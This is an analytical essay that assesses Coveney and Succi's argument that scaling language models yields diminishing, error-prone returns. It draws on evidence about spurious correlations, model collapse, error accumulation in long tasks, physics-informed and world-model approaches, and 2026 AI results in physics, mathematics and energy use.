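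That is a misreading, because the formula counts possible data sets and doesn't measure the proportion of true patterns within any one of them. A data set picked at random from all possible ones would almost certainly be noise, and its patterns would be accidents. But language models are trained on text, which is extremely compressible. Chinchilla, with its loss of about 1.94, needs on average 2.8 bits to specify a token that ordinarily takes around 32 bits to store, a saving of about nine-tenths. By the same count, strings that compress this well are even rarer than one in 10³⁹. Their rarity shows how unusual text is among all possible strings, which is why a model can learn from it.

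*Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) points out that simple patterns are much more common in natural data than in coin flips. It also gives a better reason to worry about spurious correlations, which is that two unrelated simple series, such as two steady upward trends, are far more likely to match by chance than two complicated ones. Spurious correlations are a hazard in science, but counting strings is a poor way to estimate how common they are.

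There seems to be no published rebuttal of Calude and Longo, and nothing in their mathematics requires one. Their target was narrower than language models. They wanted to refute the 2008 claim by Chris Anderson, then editor of Wired, that with enough data, correlation makes theory unnecessary. They say explicitly that they are not criticising data science itself. A follow-up, *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data* (2017), calculates how many correlations one must observe before some have to be genuine, and applies the method to votes in the US Congress and trade between countries.

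A coincidence in the training text will usually not recur in text the model has not seen, so if coincidences came to dominate as data grew, models trained on more text would predict unseen text worse. The 2020 OpenAI study found that they predicted it better as the training text grew from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Over that range, the supposed ratio of true to spurious correlations shrinks by a factor with more than 20 billion digits. Coveney and Succi suggest that low exponents reflect a "near-tie" between growing resources and the decay of true correlations, but growing resources could not nearly match a decay that fast. The OpenAI result also counts against Coveney and Highfield's claim that adding data lowers a language model's signal-to-noise ratio.

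Coveney and Succi give little weight to tests of this kind because they think success on unseen data from the same source as the training data is more likely to reflect memorisation than learning. Memorisation could explain good predictions of passages copied across the web, but it could hardly explain steady improvement on new ones. Their argument is stronger for data from a different source. A pattern can hold across the whole web and still be wrong, and they point out that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, does worse on proteins unlike those it learned from. This problem comes from unrepresentative data, and more varied data can reduce it. If the amount of data alone were the cause, more data of any kind would make the problem worse.

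### Models trained on their own output

The catastrophe at the end of the chain does have a well-documented example, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024 as "model collapse". In it, each new model is trained on data generated by the previous one. Rare cases disappear first, because a finite sample misses some of them and the next model never sees them. Eventually the model's outputs are all alike and often meaningless, according to *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025).

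Model collapse does not require fat tails. If you draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, estimate the mean and variance, draw 100 new numbers from the estimated curve, and repeat, the variance typically shrinks by about 1% a round. After 100 rounds, little more than a third of it is left. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) contains a proof that Gaussian data collapse when synthetic data fully replace real data, with a lower bound on the damage that at first grows as the square of the number of generations. Fat tails probably make collapse worse, since more of the information then lies in rare cases. But because collapse also happens without them, it is not evidence that non-Gaussian fluctuations are to blame.

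*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) points out that earlier experiments often trained models only on synthetic data, or assumed it was known which items were synthetic, and that neither is very realistic. When each generation keeps the real data and adds synthetic data to them, performance can hold steady or even improve, according to research reviewed in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025). Adding new real data at each round also works, according to other studies cited in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025).

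In the simple case of estimating an average, if each batch replaces the last, every round adds a fresh random error of the same size, and the sum of the squared errors grows without limit. If the batches accumulate, the newest one makes up half of the data in the second round, a third in the third, and so on. The squared errors added in those rounds are then 1/4, 1/9 and so on of the first, and the total never exceeds 1.65 times the first.

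How much real data this takes is still in dispute:

- *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that even 1% of real data changes the picture.
- *Position* (2025), a paper on the different meanings of "model collapse", notes that when data accumulate the real share falls towards zero. It argues that a fixed share of real data is enough to prevent collapse but is not necessary.
- Dohmatob and colleagues proved a much gloomier result in 2024, which *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises. In their setting, as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving further, and larger models can suffer more.

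These results conflict less than they seem to, because the papers use "collapse" to mean different things. A model that stops improving is a problem for scaling, but it is not getting worse with each generation. Only a decline across generations would be degenerative AI in Coveney and Succi's sense, and companies can avoid the known cause of that decline by continuing to train on the text they already have.

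### Errors within a long task

People often run all this together with a different worry, that a model working through a long task will make a mistake somewhere and ruin the result. Nothing about the training data has to be wrong for that to happen. If each step fails independently with probability $e$, and one failure spoils the task, the chance of finishing $t$ steps is $(1-e)^t$. The length that a model completes half the time is then

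$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{0.69}{e}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, the figure is 693 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible. A rise from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length, even though it looks trivial on a test of short questions.

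This is a good answer to anyone who judges progress by percentage points, but a weaker one to Coveney and Succi. Going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy halves the error rate, and their complaint is about how many resources that halving takes. If the error per step fell as the 0.1 power of resources, doubling the length of task a model can complete would still take 1,024 times the resources. The formula counts against their argument only if the error per step falls faster than that.

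Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer directly, without intermediate reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of remaining error-free within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer, and the gains did not seem to be diminishing. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes per family, so the exponent needed to settle the question is still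 unknown.

The models did worse than the formula predicts because their accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers to include a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, very large models (over 200 billion parameters) were still nearly perfect. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models still had this problem. This is probably because models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, and a text full of mistakes usually goes on to contain more.

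This is the closest finding in this area to the pile-up that Coveney and Succi have in mind, though it doesn't involve fat tails. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, and deleting the earlier turns helped the other models. In a version of the task where a model had to do all its additions in one go, with at least 80% accuracy, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps in 2025, which implies about one error in 10,000 steps. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet came second with 432. Adding up numbers from a list is much easier than most real work, and Sinha and colleagues regard success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long tasks.

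## What the authors propose instead, and what AI systems have done since

Coveney and Succi think researchers can avoid degenerative AI, in which errors feed on themselves, by working out how a problem is structured before fitting a model to the data. They write that science separates true correlations from spurious ones by building "world models", which represent how a system works and not just the patterns in its data. They say little in the preprint about how to do this, but Coveney has since filled in some of the detail with other colleagues.

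### Building known laws into a network

The best-established method is to penalise a neural network for breaking a law of physics. Suppose a network has to work out how water flows through a pipe from a few measurements. Its loss then has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + w\,L_{\text{law}}$$

The first part is the mismatch with the measurements. The second, weighted by $w$, is the amount by which the predicted flow breaks a known equation, such as the rule that as much water leaves any region as enters it. Because the equation holds everywhere, it constrains the network even where nobody has measured anything. Coveney and Highfield report that such networks do better than purely data-driven ones in fluid dynamics. They also point to NowcastNet, which combines equations of fluid flow with deep learning to make short-range rain forecasts.

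Physics-informed networks need a governing equation. Coveney and Highfield concede that the method may work poorly in economics and social systems, where the laws are unknown or poorly defined. Text poses the same problem, because nobody has a governing equation for what people write. The method therefore can't repair language models, though it could replace them in some scientific work.

### A network that predicted orbits without learning gravity

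In their 2026 follow-up, Succi and colleagues recommend world models and cite one study of them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network acquires a world model just by learning to predict. The test used ten million simulated solar systems and a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network learned to predict the planets' next positions, and did so almost perfectly for solar systems it had never seen.

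Vafa and colleagues then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it estimate the rest. By Newton's law the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The network's estimates were poor. A program that searched for the formula behind them found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance. A very simple statistical method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was feasible.

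A smaller test covered three general-purpose reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were also poor. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models had to infer this before they could apply any physical law.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the transformer's failure to its design. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so it had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. They used plain numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also let the network see only the last few positions. That is enough for Newton's law, which gives the acceleration $\vec a$, because two positions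 and the acceleration determine the next position:

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) + \vec a\,\Delta t^2$$

When the network had a long history of past positions, it fitted an ellipse through them, much as Kepler did, but with a short history it learned to represent Newtonian forces.

This partly supports Coveney and Succi, because increasing size did not solve the problem. In a simplified version of the task, representing each bin with 768 numbers instead of 32 did little to improve how the network represented space and may have made it worse, while cutting the number of bins to 128 helped a great deal. The result gives less support to Coveney and Highfield, who present the orbit study as evidence of a basic limit of current AI. An ordinary transformer succeeded after three changes, none of which contains the law of gravity, although the short history does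 build in a physicist's assumption that the future depends only on the immediate past.

### "Big AI"

"Big AI" is Coveney and Highfield's name for combining theory with machine learning. *Frontiers in Physics* published their article on it in January 2026, with Succi as its editor. They want AI to use known laws, to have parameters that correspond to physical quantities, and to go through the checks that engineers apply to simulations (verification, validation and uncertainty quantification).

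Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking that they are the right equations for the purpose. Uncertainty quantification means working out how much the answer could change given the uncertainty in the inputs. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, illustrates this with CovidSim, the epidemic simulation that influenced British policy in March 2020. Coveney's team counted 940 parameters in it and concentrated on 60. Only 19 of these dominated the predictions, and three accounted for between half and two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths. One of the three was the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, which epidemiologists can try to measure better. A network's weights have no such real-world meaning, so Coveney and Highfield argue that even if researchers found the weights responsible for most of the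 uncertainty, they would not know how to adjust them.

Their case for Big AI is mostly a list of expected benefits. They rate physics-informed AI above "pure" AI for interpretability and for handling uncertainty, but below it for scalability, which is odd in an article that criticises the scaling of pure AI. Their roadmap includes standard benchmarks comparing the two kinds in the next one to three years, and quantum and high-precision analogue computers in seven to fifteen. They give no scaling exponent for Big AI, so nobody can yet judge it by the standard Coveney and Succi applied to language models.

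### Error bars from a network's weights

Coveney has advanced one part of the programme with Wouter Edeling, of the Dutch research institute CWI. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026) describes their method for putting error bars on a trained network's predictions.

Training fixes some combinations of weights tightly and leaves others loose. If one pictures the loss as a landscape, the trained network sits at the bottom of a valley whose sides are steep in a few directions and nearly flat in most. The method finds the steepest directions without ever writing out the full table of curvatures, which for a million weights would have a trillion entries. Along each direction $j$ it lets the weights vary with a variance of

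$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{\beta\lambda_j + 1/\sigma_0^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the curvature, $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance assumed before seeing any data, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the data count. The method draws many random sets of weights from this range and runs the network with each, and the spread of the answers gives the error bar. Edeling and Coveney add directions one at a time until their 90% error bars contain at least 90% of a set of measurements held back from training.

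In standard Bayesian statistics, $\beta$ grows with the number of data points. The steep directions then hardly vary, the error bars come out too narrow, and the method has to include dozens of loose directions to compensate. Edeling and Coveney stop $\beta$ from depending on the number of data points. For a wavy curve with 50 noisy points, they needed 2 directions instead of 31. For a network with about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete, they needed 3, while the standard version's error bars covered only about 60% of the measurements even with 50 directions.

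One drawback of the change is that the error bars no longer narrow as data accumulate. The concrete result also looks better than it is, because the same roughly 100 measurements were used both to choose the number of directions and to assess coverage. Those measurements came from the same data set as the training examples, too, and Coveney and Succi consider that kind of validation "of distinctly limited value".

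The test closest to a language model used REINVENT, a network with 1.6 million weights that writes molecules as strings of characters. Edeling and Coveney looked only at how varying the weights changed the output and did not try to produce error bars. The share of chemically valid molecules fell from 87% to 69% when they varied the weights along one direction, and to 44% along three. They leave fine-tuned language models to future work, and Highfield notes that nobody has yet shown the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

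### Letting a model guess and something else check

Coveney and Succi also suggest letting language models hallucinate and having other components pick out the good ideas, an approach that fits these models much better. Their example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes variants of a computer program. An automatic test scores each variant, and an evolutionary algorithm keeps the best ones as starting points for the next round.

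Some simple arithmetic shows why this can work. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a checker never accepts a wrong proof. After 460 attempts, the chance of having at least one correct proof is

$$1 - 0.99^{460} \approx 99\%$$

and the system never returns a wrong one. The model's error rate affects how long the search takes, but the reliability of the result depends on the checker.

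This undercuts what Coveney and Succi write about newer systems. Their analysis leaves out reasoning models, for which they consider loss an even poorer guide to performance. Their examples of diminishing returns are GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which they judged disappointing for its 2 trillion parameters because of users' opinions and a delayed release. Yet they call it "highly unlikely" that agents (systems that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with tools) will scale sustainably, insofar as their components share the flaws of language models. That conclusion does not follow if a checker can remove the components' errors. In the next few sentences they recommend AlphaEvolve and describe reasoning models and tool use as productive steps, so they are less hostile to agents than "highly unlikely" suggests.

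### Physics and mathematics in 2026

AI agents have since done very well at the sort of quantitative work that Coveney and Succi had in mind. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without human hints, got 49 right for $116 in total, or $2.33 per problem. Several of its correct answers at first seemed wrong because the experts' own solutions contained errors.

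One of the problems describes a fluid flowing over a flat plate and asks for the size of the first disturbances that develop near the plate. The agent is expected to write and run a conventional simulation that solves the equations of fluid motion numerically on a three-dimensional grid, then analyse the result. The simulation's error shrinks at the rate of the numerical method it uses, whatever the exponent of the language model's loss. The comparison between language models and grid or Monte Carlo methods therefore matters much less once a language model can use those methods itself.

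This result counts most heavily against Coveney and Succi's pessimism about scientific reliability, because no outside checker corrected the answers before grading. But Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once, and 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of about 89%. A physicist also can't tell from an average which answers to distrust, so Coveney's demand for error bars remains unmet. And the problems involve applying known techniques to extend existing results. Chandra and colleagues find that agents are not good at choosing interesting questions or at switching to an easier one when stuck, and they know of no notable breakthrough by an agent in theoretical physics.

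AI systems have since produced several results in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, can blow up in finite time. The proof settled one of the Millennium Prize problems, and Succi has published on fluid dynamics since at least the 1990s. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have also solved the "dying percolation conjecture". The conjecture is that a grid whose links are switched on at random has no infinite connected cluster exactly at the threshold where such clusters first become possible. That proof has a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

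Formal proofs fit the advice to pair a generator with a checker almost perfectly. They are harder to reconcile with the preprint's claim that language models "lack novelty". The evidence for that claim was that the models know very few jokes and that models from three companies all chose 27 when asked for a random number between 1 and 50. If Lean only confirmed a finished proof, the model also completed a very long argument without a fatal error, which would be unexpected if errors inevitably accumulate.

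AI systems do worse on less tidy work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October the leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65% against the standard that Epoch expects of its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November the newer Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but still no model met the standard on any task, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

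The models' weaknesses in research tasks were mostly in judgement. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) likewise writes that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. The scaling argument predicts inaccuracy, so it doesn't explain these failures. A shortage of programs that can check the work explains them better. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and no program can grade a research plan the way Lean grades a proof.

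### Where the gains came from

OpenAI does not disclose how much of the progress came from larger models. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits pretraining (the initial training on text), reinforcement learning and alignment together. It also reports that the score on an internal hallucination test, where lower is better, fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for Astra. With an exponent of 0.1, cutting an error rate by that much would take about 40,000 times the resources. Such a large increase between two models is implausible, so either the error rate has a much higher exponent than the loss or most of the improvement came from something other than scale.

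On the university-level problems in *Physics* (2025), Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scores 88.5% and Astra scores 90.4%. GPT-4.5 probably had hundreds of times as many parameters as Qwen. Both Qwen and Astra reason before answering. These results suggest that reasoning training and better data can bring much of the improvement that was expected from larger models, though developers may also have trained Qwen on larger models' answers.

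The gap is much wider on research problems. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 88.2% on the university problems but solved 27 of the 50 in *TheoPhysEval*, where Astra solved 49. The leading models still have a large advantage on hard problems, which could come from their size, their training or both.

Computation at answer time is easier to see in what the runs cost. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which gives agents whole physics research projects, lists an average cost per run of $2.79 for GPT-5.6 Sol at its "xhigh" effort setting and $10.35 at "max". For Astra at "max" the average was $27, and the most expensive 5% of runs cost over $90. Web search seems to matter less. Without it, Astra still solved 46 of Chandra and colleagues' problems, close enough to its score with search that the difference could be chance. But Astra could still write and run its own programs, and Chandra and colleagues did not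 test it without that ability.

Overall, the evidence suggests that Coveney and Succi were right to doubt that size alone would be enough, but wrong to expect systems built on language models to inherit the models' limits.

### Electricity

Succi and colleagues warn that "bigger is better" leads to "energy burnout", but do not measure energy use. Coveney and Highfield say language models require tens of gigawatt-hours of electricity and will soon require hundreds. Ten gigawatt-hours is roughly what a thousand American homes use in a year.

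The preprint compares the gigawatts that AI consumes with the 20 watts of a human brain, a ratio of about a hundred million. But those machines serve a great many people at once, so it is fairer to compare electricity per task. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the $2.33 charged for running Astra on a physics problem would buy about 23 kilowatt-hours. A brain uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour working day. Unless OpenAI sells below cost, the ratio is therefore at most about 150, excluding the energy used for training.

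Energy per task is probably falling as well, since Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of performance is dropping faster for AI than it did for any other transformative technology. Total energy use can still rise if people use AI much more, and Epoch's upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion agents could soon be running.
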